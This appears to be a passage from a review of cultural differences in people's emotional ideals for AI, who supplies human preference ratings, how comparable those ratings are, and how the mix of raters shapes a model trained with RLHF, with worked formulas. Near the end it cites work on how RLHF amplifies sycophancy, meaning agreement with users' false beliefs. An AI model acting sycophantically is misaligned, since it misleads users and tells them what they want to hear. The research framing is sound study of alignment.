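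*A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pooled the individual answers of more than 31,000 people from 124 data sets. European Americans valued excitement and similar states more than East Asians did, by a modest 0.32 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the European American would value these states more about 59% of the time.

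Contrary to the theory, European Americans valued calm slightly more than East Asians did, by 0.15 standard deviations. Tsai and colleagues found that European Americans came to value calm more over the two decades of data, and they list financial crises, political polarisation, gun violence and social media as possible reasons. A developer who relied on the early studies would therefore underestimate how much European Americans value calm.

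The scoring method may also have contributed. The researchers standardised each person's ratings around that person's own average to remove differences in scale use, so a score measures how much someone values a state relative to the others on the list. East Asians were 0.51 standard deviations less averse to dull and sluggish states, and higher scores for those states automatically lower the other scores. Comparing calm with excitement within each group largely avoids this problem. On the published averages, both groups valued calm more than excitement, European Americans by 0.30 on the standardised scale and East Asians by 0.39.

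Some cultures outside the West also value excitement. *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?*, a comparison of Japan and Brazil, describes Latin American cultures as valuing excitement over calm because lively emotional expression helps people there form relationships.

People seem to apply their ideals for their own feelings to others too, though someone who wants to feel calm might still enjoy a lively companion. Bencharit, Blevins and colleagues (2025), in *Leader Choices Reflect Cultural Differences in Ideal Affect More During Organizational Growth*, review experiments in which European Americans were more likely than Hong Kong Chinese and other East Asians to choose an excited physician over a calm one, and to hire an excited job applicant. One reason was that European Americans found excited people more trustworthy and knowledgeable than the East Asian participants did. Users might likewise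 differ in how much they trust a chatbot that gives medical advice in an upbeat tone, but this is an inference, because the participants were judging people.

### What do people want from an imagined AI?

In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked people directly about AI and analysed answers from 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read about one of six future systems for managing a home, someone's well-being, a team, a student's learning, wildlife conservation or a factory's production. Participants then described their ideal AI by choosing between the two statements in each of nine pairs, such as "AI does not have feelings and emotions" and "AI has feelings and emotions".

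The paper reports averages, counting the first statement in each pair as 1 and the second as 2. If a share p of the group chose the second statement, the average is

1 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 1 + p

The averages for feelings and emotions were 1.24, 1.44 and 1.82, so 24% of European Americans, 44% of African Americans and 82% of Chinese participants preferred an AI that has them. The published standard deviations of 0.43, 0.50 and 0.39 fit these shares, because the standard deviation for a two-way choice with share p should be about √(p(1 − p)), which gives 0.43, 0.50 and 0.38.

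The same conversion works for the other pairs, four of which appear here below feelings and emotions:

| Preferred in an ideal AI | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Needs care from people as well as providing it | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| Maintains a personal connection with people | 21% | 36% | 66% |
| Behaves differently across situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |
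| Interacts with people on the AI's terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

At these sample sizes, the shares for feelings and emotions have a margin of error of 7 to 10 percentage points, far less than the gap between the Chinese and European American groups. The Chinese participants were also younger, wealthier relative to their country and more often men, but the cultural differences in overall preferences remained when Ge and colleagues controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI.

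They explain the results by how people see themselves in relation to their surroundings. On this account, European Americans tend to see themselves as separate from their environment and want to control it, while Chinese people tend to see themselves as connected to it and accept its influence. The ratings fit the part about connection better than the part about control. On a five-point scale, Chinese participants rated a sense of connection with AI at 3.81, compared with 2.61 for European Americans. The gap for control was smaller, with Chinese participants at 3.72 and European Americans at 4.21, and the Chinese group still considered control important.

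The Chinese participants may also have liked the idea of an AI that does more. In all nine pairs, most of them chose the statement that gave the AI a more active role, even when this meant letting it set the terms of an interaction. Some of the 82% may reflect this general enthusiasm rather than a wish for emotion.

The question was also about having feelings, which is different from expressing them. A person might want kind words from a system that feels nothing, or want an AI that has feelings but doesn't express them. None of the six systems was a general chatbot or a companion. Only about 20 people per group would have read about each system, and Ge and colleagues combined the answers. We therefore can't tell whether people who wanted emotion in a well-being assistant would also want it in a factory AI.

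In this survey, the Chinese participants were the most favourable to an AI with emotions. This counts against inferring from the work on ideal affect that East Asian users want an unemotional AI because they value excitement less. The Chinese participants may well want a calm AI with emotions, but the survey didn't include that question.

Research on bonding with chatbots suggests something similar. *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* (Setionago, 2025) describes two studies by Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine, published in the Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology. One surveyed 675 students of East Asian or European descent in Canada, and the other surveyed 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States. Participants said how much they thought they would enjoy talking to a chatbot, and how they would feel about someone else forming a social connection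 with one.

Chinese and Japanese adults were more positive about such conversations than American adults. In Canada, students of East Asian descent were less uncomfortable with the idea of other people bonding with chatbots than students of European descent were. Among the East Asian students, those born outside Canada expected to enjoy a conversation more than those born there did. This suggests that upbringing matters as well as ancestry, though people who move abroad to live or study may also differ in other ways.

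Folk and colleagues emphasise anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to nonhuman things. Chinese participants anthropomorphised technology the most, followed by Japanese and then American participants. Someone who sees a chatbot as somewhat like a person may find its sympathy less strange. Greater exposure to social chatbots in East Asia may also play a part, but it did not fully account for the differences. Setionago notes that some earlier studies found Westerners more accepting of robots, so the pattern is not well established.

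### What do people choose when they see real replies?

The participants in these surveys did not judge any AI outputs. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 7,960 conversations in English between 21 language models and 1,394 people from 74 countries, taken from the PRISM data set. People scored each of two to four replies to the same message on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers then used a classifier to estimate the probability that a reply contained features such as reasoning, compassion, curiosity or a personal story.

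Reasoning and nuance, which the researchers merged into one measure, had the largest positive effect on which reply scored highest. The published coefficient is 1.036, for a change in the classifier's probability from 0 to 1. For a rise of 0.1, the odds of scoring highest are multiplied by

e^(0.1 × 1.036) ≈ 1.11

so they increase by about 11%. Kyrychenko and colleagues report 18% because they took a tenth of the effect of going all the way from 0 to 1, which overstates the effect of a small step. By the same calculation, a rise of 0.1 in personal storytelling lowered the odds by about 4%.

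The scores followed a similar pattern. A rise of 0.1 in reasoning and nuance increased them by about 13%, and the same rise in compassion increased them by about 2%, but in personal storytelling it reduced them by about 6%. Replies that showed more curiosity, which includes asking follow-up questions, were slightly more likely to score highest but received slightly lower scores on average. A developer could therefore draw opposite conclusions about follow-up questions from the same people's feedback, depending on whether the training data consisted of choices or scores.

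The researchers compared white with non-white users rather than comparing countries, so the analysis shows which replies an internationally mixed group preferred, but not that people in 74 countries agreed. Preferences for compassion and respect were fairly consistent between the two groups. This is a coarse test of culture, because it would put the African American and Chinese participants from the survey by Ge and colleagues into a single group, although 44% of the African American participants and 82% of the Chinese participants wanted an AI with feelings. All the conversations were also in English, so people who would normally use a chatbot in another language may have judged its tone differently.

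The dislike of personal stories need not conflict with the wish for an AI that has feelings, because a chatbot's stories about its own life are normally invented. A user could want a compassionate chatbot and still object if it claimed to have lost its own father. The classifier's category covers stories that support a point, not emotional language in general, so the result is weak evidence about warmth. The weak effect of compassion is also hard to interpret, because participants talked about their values, controversial topics or any subject they liked, and many of these conversations may have given the model little reason to show compassion.

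### Why might ideals and choices differ?

People answering a survey can consider emotion on its own. When they compare two real replies, they also judge accuracy, usefulness and length. A person who wants a warm chatbot may choose the colder reply because it correctly explains how to register a death. If the developer records only the choice, it will look like a preference for coldness. So if compassion has only a weak effect in preference data, this does not show that people were insincere when they asked for it in a survey.

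A stated preference can also change how people experience a reply. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people said whether they would rather talk to an AI or a human, but did not always get their choice. AI outperformed humans in short empathic conversations mainly because of the ratings from people who had wanted an AI. When a language model coded the AI's replies for empathy, the results did not differ significantly between people who had wanted an AI and people who had not. This suggests that the first group experienced similar replies as more empathic, unless the coding missed a difference that the participants noticed.

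The experiment suggests how a difference in attitudes could affect preference data, although it did not compare cultures. If Chinese raters are more open to emotional AI than American raters, they may score the same sympathetic reply higher even when both groups would describe its wording the same way. Talking to an AI also shifted people's preferences, even when they had not chosen it, so answers about an imagined AI may become outdated as people use real ones.

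### Task and situation

People may want different emotions from the same chatbot when they are celebrating a promotion and when they are losing a business. Evidence about human leaders suggests that the situation can matter about as much as culture. Bencharit and colleagues asked 304 people to imagine choosing a leader for an organisation they belonged to, during either growth or a crisis. Participants rated how much they wanted the leader to have various qualities, and the researchers again standardised each person's answers. The averages for excitement were:

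| Group | During growth | During a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| European American | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| East Asian American | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Hong Kong Chinese | 0.24 | 0.21 |

During growth, European Americans wanted a more excited leader than Hong Kong Chinese, by 0.22. During a crisis the gap was 0.09, too small to distinguish from chance. The difference between growth and crisis was 0.16 among European Americans and 0.34 among East Asian Americans, although the latter group had only 44 people. In two further studies, 449 and 558 people chose between excited, calm and neutral candidates for a student organisation. Cultural differences again appeared during growth and disappeared during decline.

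If this carries over to AI, users from different cultures should disagree more about a chatbot's responses to good news than about its responses to bad news. Bereavement may be an exception. In the study by Koopmann-Holm and colleagues, Americans and Germans differed over which sympathy cards were comforting, though they disagreed about whether to acknowledge pain rather than how excited to sound. Bad news might therefore reduce cultural differences over excitement without affecting those over sadness.

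The type of conversation also mattered in the PRISM data. When the published figures are converted as before, a rise of 0.1 in reasoning and nuance increased a reply's odds of scoring highest by about 8% when people talked about whatever they liked, but by about 16% when they chose a controversial topic. A developer who compared ratings from two countries without matching topics could easily mistake such a difference for a cultural one.

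What people say they want from an AI in general may not predict how they want it to adapt to particular situations. In the survey by Ge and colleagues, only 33% of European Americans wanted an AI that behaves differently across situations, compared with 89% of Chinese participants. Yet when Bencharit and colleagues asked about leaders, European Americans wanted different emotions from them during growth than during a crisis, while Hong Kong Chinese wanted much the same in both. These findings do not directly contradict each other, because the samples came from different places and people may want different things from a leader than from a chatbot. Developers could test this by showing people in each country several replies to the same good or bad news, with the same information in different tones, and seeing which they choose.

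## Who are the raters, and can their ratings be compared?

A developer running such a test would know where its raters lived and which languages they spoke, but the public rarely knows this about the people whose ratings shaped commercial models.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about what they make public. One question concerns the people who produce a company's human-generated data: where they live, how the company pays them and what protections they have. It is one of 34 questions about the resources that go into a model. On those 34, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored three points or fewer, and Mistral and Midjourney scored zero. One company scored all 34 points, so such disclosure is possible.

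*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) listed data labour among the topics on which most or all developers remained opaque. In 2025, 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

Even a complete answer would leave out much of what matters. A company could disclose that its raters live in Kenya without saying which languages they grew up speaking or whether they rate replies meant for Kenyans. Some developers also hire raters through specialist firms, such as Turing, Mercor and Scale AI, which Wan and colleagues mention. These developers may not know much about their raters.

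### Raters in the open data sets

Researchers can learn more from the few public preference data sets. The figures in this table come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), who collected Community Alignment, the largest of the three data sets.

| | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
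| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Identifies which rater made each judgement | No | Yes | Yes |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Anthropic's raters made nearly 1,500 comparisons each on average, so one person's taste could noticeably affect the data. The public version does not show who made which choice, so people outside Anthropic cannot check whether this happened.

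Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues set out to include a much wider range of people in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and paid £9 an hour. They matched their British and American samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and recruited separately in 33 other countries. The raters were born in 75 countries, but they all spoke English, and the sample still skews White, Western and educated. A Mexican rater in PRISM speaks English and does paid online studies, and may have little in common with a Mexican user who does neither.

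PRISM's design also makes cultural comparisons difficult. Raters wrote their own prompts and scored the replies they received, so no two people judged the same reply. If Brazilians gave lower scores than Britons, the Brazilians might be stricter or might have asked harder questions.

Community Alignment partly solves this problem, because at least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts. Zhang and colleagues hired raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. Raters also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, which could help separate reading differences from norm differences. A rater might write that a reply "sounds fake" or is "too personal". But where people in different countries judged replies in different languages, their ratings could differ because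 of the wording.

Raters can only disagree about the replies they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but raters' choices won't reveal this if the model writes only secular replies. When the researchers had 21 models answer everyday prompts, on average only 15% of the sets of four replies from the same model included one that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%. The same problem probably affects emotional tone. If all four condolence messages are effusive, the data cannot show whether anyone would have preferred a more restrained one.

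### Readers and writers from different cultures

Raters may also come from a different culture than the people whose emotions they judge. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) presents 58,009 Reddit comments that raters labeled as neutral or with emotions from a list of 27, partly for use in building empathetic chatbots. Raters were asked to identify the emotion the writer expressed, so the labels record perceived emotion. All 82 raters were native English speakers from India, while many of the writers were presumably American because Reddit is an American site, though the researchers selected comments by language and not by country.

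Demszky and colleagues defend using only Indian raters by citing a finding that Indian and American English speakers judge emotions along largely the same dimensions. That finding comes from the experiment in which American and Indian listeners judged tone of voice, so it is not evidence about whether an Indian reader would notice sarcasm or understatement in an American's written comment. But the data set's page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, quotes the researchers' warning that using only Indian raters is among the biases likely to affect the labels.

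At least two raters chose the same label for 94% of the comments, and at least three did for 31%, but even high agreement would not show that the labels are correct. If three raters all miss the same American joke, they will agree and still be wrong about the writer. Researchers could check the labels by having American readers relabel the comments or, better, by asking the writers what they meant.

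Grief had some of the lowest rater agreement in GoEmotions, and raters used the admiration label about 30 times as often. The dataset is therefore a weak basis for teaching a model to recognise grief, whatever the raters' culture.

Speech data have a similar problem. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 400 studies, lists the subjectivity of emotion labels among the sources of bias in speech AI.

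### Does geography matter beyond age, gender and ethnicity?

If demographics explained all the differences between raters, a developer could balance the pool on age, gender and ethnicity and ignore geography. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) tested whether they do, using safety ratings, in which people judge whether text or images are harmful, offensive or stereotyped. Their search produced 1,062 candidate records, but only eight data sets reported both demographics and geographic information such as country of birth or residence, which leaves researchers very little to work with. Many of the other records may not have contained ratings at all, so the search does not show that under 1% of safety data sets record geography.

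They sorted the raters' countries into cultural zones, such as Latin America, which draw on the World Values Survey, and fitted a model of the form

rating = β₀ + demographics + cultural zone + rater + item + error

The rater term accounts for some people being stricter than others, and the item term accounts for some content being worse. Adding the cultural zone to a model that already included demographics significantly improved the fit in six of the eight data sets.

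Geographic differences remain after controlling for demographics, but they are small. Adding the zone reduced the unexplained variation in strictness between raters by an average of 4.6% (median 2.7%). Much of this average comes from one data set, CulturalFrames, where the reduction was 18.5%. CulturalFrames did not record ethnicity, and raters from each culture judged different images, so the zone's apparent effect may partly reflect ethnicity or differences between the images. Three of the six data sets had people from several countries judge the same items and also recorded age, gender and ethnicity. In those three, the reductions were 1.1%, 3.2% and 6.5%.

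The model also gives each zone a single number, which raises or lowers all its raters' scores alike. If people in one zone tend to give higher ratings on any scale, this will look like an effect of culture on safety judgements. The analysis shows that rater pools from different regions produce different ratings, but it cannot show whether the difference comes from their norms or from how they use the scale.

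Saakyan and colleagues also divided the countries into four groups according to their values, and called an item culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one group would probably consider it unsafe. In most of the data sets, roughly 10% of the items were culturally sensitive. A developer who left out the one group likely to consider an item unsafe would label it safe.

The 10% depends on a lenient rule, and a stricter one lowered the rate to about 3%. With the smallest panels allowed, three raters in each of two groups, the lenient rule counts an item as culturally sensitive on a split of two votes to none. If a third of the people in each group would call an item unsafe, about 19% of such items would count as culturally sensitive by chance with panels this small, even though the groups do not differ. Most of the real panels were larger, which should reduce false alarms, but some of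 the 10% is probably noise.

For new data sets, Saakyan and colleagues recommend recording where raters were born or have lived longest. Current residence can mislead if a rater has just moved, and raters with several nationalities may report whichever one earns them the most on a rating platform.

### How many raters make a reliable judgement?

A difference between two groups means little if people within each group hardly agree. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) measured this agreement with 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two replies. Some participants read the replies, and others heard a synthetic voice speak them. About nine people in each format scored each reply from 1 to 100.

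The researchers calculated the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies and not from the raters or chance. For a single rater it was only 0.31 for audio and 0.24 for text. If r is this figure and k is the number of raters, then

reliability of the average score = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With about nine raters, this gives an agreement of 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text. Agreement of at least 0.75 is commonly considered good, so text is just below the threshold. The formula implies that reaching 0.75 would take seven raters for audio and ten for text.

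Anthropic's data and PRISM have one rater per prompt. Random errors may still average out over many prompts, but when a reply has only one judgement, nobody can tell whether that judgement reflects the rater's culture, a personal habit or a moment's inattention.

Reliability also applies only to the pool the raters came from. Broukhim and colleagues recruited all their participants from Prolific's US pool. Nine Koreans might agree just as firmly as nine Americans about which of two voices sounds more sincere, but choose the other voice.

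The format of the replies can also change which one raters prefer. Text and audio raters preferred the same reply for only 53 of the 100 prompts, no better than chance, although the words were identical. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because any difference in average scores, however small, decided the winner, and agreement rose when the researchers counted only clearer wins. Measuring how often two separate panels of text raters agree would help show how much is noise.

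Noise probably doesn't explain everything, though. The researchers' statistical model fitted significantly better when they let the effect of audio vary from prompt to prompt. The winner changed for 68% of the prompts that made sense only with an earlier message, compared with 35% of the others. A developer who compared text ratings from Brazil with audio ratings from Japan could easily mistake an effect of format for a cultural difference.

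### When the same score means different things

Suppose that two groups rate replies for warmth, and that their scores follow

score = a + b·w + error

A group's score for a reply can be written as a + bw, where w is the warmth the raters perceive, a is where their scores start, and b is how much their scores rise with each unit of warmth. In Group 1, a is 0 and b is 1. Group 2 perceives the same warmth but habitually scores one point higher, so its a is 1. A reply with a warmth of 4 scores 4 in Group 1 and 5 in Group 2. If Group 2 also had a b of 0.5, the gap between its scores for a warm reply and a cool one would be half as large as in Group 1.

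Measurement invariance means that a and b are the same in both groups. To test for it, researchers ask several related questions, such as how warm, kind and caring a reply is, each with its own a and b. They first let all these values differ between the groups, then require the b values to match, and then the a values too. If either requirement makes the model fit clearly worse, at least one question works differently in the two groups. Researchers can compare how much scores rise or fall within each group if the b values match, but to compare the groups' averages, they need the a values to match too.

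Suppose the average answers for "warm", "kind" and "caring" are 4, 4 and 4 in Group 1 and 4, 4 and 5.5 in Group 2. With enough raters, the test will flag "caring", which may have a broader meaning in Group 2's language. But if Group 2's averages are 5, 5 and 5, the test will flag nothing, and the researchers may conclude that Group 2 perceives more warmth. The test cannot detect a habit that raises every answer equally, so the checks on the Chinese empathy scale could not rule out scale use either.

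Researchers could look for such a habit by having both groups rate a few reference items that the groups are known to perceive alike. Recorded laughs and sobs might work for voices, since people recognise them fairly well across cultures. It is harder to think of an equivalent for condolence messages.

Comparing replies directly avoids part of the problem. Kirk and colleagues, who used a slider in PRISM, acknowledge that scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are. The usual model of preference data makes the probability of choosing reply A over reply B depend only on the difference between their values to the rater:

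P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v_A − v_B)))

If everyone in Group 2 adds a point to both replies, the difference between them stays the same. When A is worth one unit more than B, both groups choose A 73% of the time.

But many rating forms also allow ties, and people can differ in how readily they declare one. Suppose that both groups value A one unit more than B. Group 1 declares a tie when the replies seem to be within 0.5 units of each other, and Group 2 when they seem to be within 1.5. With the same random variation as before, the rounded results are:

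| | Group 1 (threshold 0.5) | Group 2 (threshold 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 62% | 38% |
| Declare a tie | 20% | 55% |
| Choose B | 18% | 8% |
| A's share of wins if the developer discards ties | 77% | 83% |
| A's share if each tie counts as half a win | 72% | 65% |

Although the groups have the same opinion of the replies, Group 2 seems to like A more than Group 1 does if the developer discards ties, and less if the developer splits them. Discarding ties also gives Group 1 more influence, because if each group made 100 comparisons, Group 1 would contribute about 80 to the training data and Group 2 only 45.

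If a developer forbids ties, raters who see no difference have to choose on some other basis, such as the order of the replies. Participants in the study of text and audio tended to score the second reply slightly higher, so developers who force a choice should vary the order.

That study also suggests that thresholds for declaring a winner differ in practice. When raters declared a winner, their scores for the two replies differed by an average of 41.7 points for text and 27.9 for audio. When they declared a tie, the average gap was only three or four points in both formats. Broukhim and colleagues interpret the smaller winning gap for audio as a sign of a lower threshold. This evidence is indirect, because the average gap also depends on how different the replies seemed.

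Either way, the difference matters if a developer uses one fixed cut-off to turn scores into comparisons. The median gap for audio was 20 points, so treating smaller gaps as ties would discard about half of the audio raters' declared preferences, but far fewer of the text raters'. A cultural group that uses a narrow part of the scale would lose preferences in the same way.

### AI judges

Developers also use language models to rate replies, which is cheaper than hiring people, but a model may use the rating scale differently than people do. In the study of text and audio, GPT-4o scored replies about 10 points higher than the American raters did in both formats. Its scores typically differed from the human average by 12 to 14 points, so much of the error could be a constant shift, which would cancel out when comparing its scores for different replies.

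*REGARD* (Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues, 2026) compared how AI judges and people read emotion in 300 Russian-language replies, written by language models, about people, places and events in the former Soviet Union. Fifteen people rated each reply's valence, arousal and dominance (how powerful its subject seemed). The average scores of two AI judges correlated with the human averages at 0.85 for valence, 0.57 for arousal and 0.51 for dominance.

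The human raters also agreed with each other less about arousal than about valence, which limits how high any correlation with their average can be. A standard correction for this disagreement raises the correlations to roughly 0.96 for valence and 0.77 for arousal. The AI judges therefore seem to have followed people's readings of valence closely and of arousal less well.

Chetvergov and colleagues describe three large errors, which they attribute to the AI judges relying on surface wording. The judges scored a text about the scientist Lotfi Zadeh, with phrases such as "enormous contribution", at 0.50 for arousal on a scale from 0 to 1, while people gave it 0.25. The judges also rated a diplomatic text about Uzbeks in Kazakhstan as very positive (0.90), while people found it ambivalent (0.43). These cases are hand-picked, but they suggest that an AI judge might overrate the sympathy in a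 condolence message that Helen finds gushing. The study did not compare human raters from different cultures, so it cannot show which culture's readings the judges match best.

Safety ratings hint that raters' culture may affect feedback data. For *DIASAFETY-CC*, Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar asked three Nigerian and three Indian volunteers to relabel 1,095 English dialogues from a data set that they say was labeled by Western raters. The original labels marked 501 dialogues as unsafe, and the new ones marked 959. GPT-4o agreed more with the original labels, which may reflect a Western leaning. But six volunteers cannot represent Nigeria and India, and a dialogue was relabeled as unsafe even if only half of the volunteers judged it so. Classifiers had also produced the original labels for two of the five categories, which contain just over half of the dialogues, so GPT-4o may partly have been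 agreeing with classifiers rather than with Western raters.

Telling a model whose views to adopt does not reliably solve the problem. Six models told to play people from 15 countries hardly changed their emotion labels from one country to another. Saakyan and colleagues had similar difficulty when they trained two models and prompted two others to predict the safety judgements of their four cultural groups. In the largest data set, the models did not consistently beat a rule that called everything unsafe, and they did worst for two of the groups.

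Saakyan and colleagues had somewhat more success using models to find the items on which cultures disagree, so that developers could send those items to a more diverse panel. The better model scored 0.72 on a measure that penalises both missed items and false alarms. Flagging every item in their evenly balanced test would score about 0.67, so the model would not yet greatly reduce the amount of human rating developers need.

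## How does the mix of raters change what a model learns?

Two developers could train the same starting model on comparisons of the same condolence messages and end up with chatbots that express emotion differently, because they hired different raters. According to the standard theory of preference training, the size of the difference depends on what the raters prefer, how many comparisons each group of raters contributes, and how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point.

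### From raters' choices to the model's replies

Suppose raters in group A, which includes Rosa, choose the effusive condolence message over the restrained one 75% of the time, and raters in group B, which includes Helen, do so 35% of the time. These figures are invented. The arithmetic is the same whether group B's raters find the effusive message insincere (a reading difference) or too effusive for a machine (a norm difference).

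When a developer pools the comparisons, the result is a weighted average of the groups' preferences, as Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, point out:

P = w·p_A + (1 − w)·p_B

Here p_A and p_B are the shares of each group's choices that favor the effusive reply, w is group A's share of all the comparisons rather than of the raters, and P is the pooled preference. If p_A is 0.75, p_B is 0.35, and group A supplies 70% of the comparisons, P is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.35, or 63%.

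The reward model then turns this percentage into a gap Δr between the two replies' rewards. It uses the previous section's formula for paired comparisons, known as the Bradley-Terry model. Solving that formula for the gap gives

Δr = ln(P / (1 − P))

The reward gap is therefore the log-odds of the pooled preference. For 63% it is ln(0.63/0.37), or 0.53.

Finally, the developer trains the language model to earn high rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training finds the best possible compromise, the model will write reply y with probability

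π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing that reply, r(y) is the reply's reward, β is the strength of the pull towards the starting model, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With only two possible replies, this simplifies to

odds of the effusive reply = starting odds × (P / (1 − P))^(1/β)

With β at 0.2, the exponent is 5. If the model starts out equally likely to be effusive or not, raising the pooled odds of 63 to 37 to the fifth power gives odds of about 14 to 1, so the trained model is effusive 93% of the time.

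| A's share of the comparisons | Pooled preference for the effusive reply | Reward gap | Model is effusive, β = 1 | Model is effusive, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 1.10 | 75% | 99.6% |
| 70% | 63% | 0.53 | 63% | 93% |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 73% |
| 30% | 47% | −0.12 | 47% | 35% |
| 0% | 35% | −0.62 | 35% | 4% |

The model reproduces the pooled share when β is 1 and exaggerates it when β is lower. At that lower setting, changing A's share of the pool from 70% to 30% moves the pooled preference by 16 percentage points but the model's behaviour by 58. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that mistakes in combining preferences can look minor in the reward model and grow when the developer optimises against it.

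The model becomes mostly effusive once group A supplies more than 37.5% of the comparisons. This threshold is below half because the rate at which A's raters choose the effusive response is further from 50% than the rate for B's raters.

Direct preference optimisation has the same problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the method replaces the explicit reward with an implicit one, without a theory of whose preferences count.

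### When the starting model already has a style

The table is for a starting model that is equally likely to be effusive or restrained. If the model is effusive only 1% of the time, the pool with 70% A raters would raise this to about 13% with β at 0.2, and to less than 2% with β at 1. A higher β keeps the model closer to its starting habits, so training is less likely to exaggerate the preference of the majority of raters.

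Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that standard training reproduces the reward model's preferences exactly only if β, the strength of the pull towards the starting model, is 1 and the starting model gives every reply the same probability, which no real language model does. They call the extreme case, in which the trained model virtually ignores a minority's preference, preference collapse. A very lopsided starting model can cause this even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Removing the pull can also cause it, because if 51% of raters prefer one reply, a model that only maximises reward will always write that reply.

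One proposal is to replace the pull towards the starting model with a bonus for spreading probability over many replies. In theory, the trained model would then be effusive 63% of the time, whichever model it started from. The first version made OPT-1.3B write nonsense, because the bonus also rewards meaningless strings of words. A second version applies the bonus only to replies that the starting model finds reasonably likely. It reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model by 41% on OPT-1.3B and 29% on Llama-2-7B, both of which are small and old by current standards.

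Matching the pool's proportions would not necessarily satisfy more people. A model that is effusive 63% of the time, regardless of who is asking, would often send Helen the effusive message and Rosa the restrained one.

### Which traits grow in training?

Real models can write a condolence message in countless ways, and effusive messages differ from restrained ones in more than emotion. They may be longer, for example, or contain more practical advice. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a formula for how much training changes the frequency of any trait. In the notation used here, it is

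change = q · (1 − q) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where q is the share of the starting model's replies that have the trait, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) among replies with and without it. In the worked example, with the restrained reply's reward set to zero, q is 0.5, m₁ is 14.3, m₀ is 1 and Z is 7.65. The change is 0.43, which takes the model from 50% to 93%.

The formula does not account for why a reply earns a high reward. If effusive replies score well because they also explain how to register a death, training will make the model more effusive even if raters don't care about effusiveness. If a model is almost never effusive to begin with, q(1 − q) is close to zero, so effusiveness will hardly increase unless the reward gap is very large.

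A few replies with unusually high rewards can also reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every restrained reply gets a reward of 0, while 90% of effusive replies get −0.2 and the other 10% get 1. Effusive replies score slightly worse on average. With β at 2, the model becomes very slightly less effusive. With β at 0.2, it becomes effusive about 94% of the time, because training concentrates on the few effusive replies with a high reward. A developer who checks only average rewards could miss this shift.

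Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest correction that stops a trait from becoming more common, which is to subtract β·ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every reply that has it. In the two-reply example, this is 0.53, the same as the reward gap, so the model stays at 50%. They designed the correction for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false beliefs, where any increase is undesirable. A developer who used it for emotional character would be assuming that the starting model had the right level of effusiveness. The developer would also need a reliable detector of effusiveness, and people from different cultures may disagree about what counts as effusive.

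### Why hiring more raters may not help

Collecting more labels does not remove a preference that raters share. If a developer hires only from group A, the raters will choose the effusive reply about 75% of the time, whether there are a hundred of them or a million. The larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of group A's preference.

Clustering is a separate problem that affects precision. Raters who work for the same vendor in the same city may receive the same training, discuss difficult cases and share a culture, so each additional rater provides less new information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with a formula from survey statistics, the Kish design effect:

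effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

The effective number of independent raters is N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where N is the number of raters, n is the number in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between judgements within a cluster. The formula assumes equal clusters and one judgement per rater. For 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, the denominator is 20.9, so the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The value 0.1 is illustrative because nobody has measured this correlation among the raters who produce preference data.

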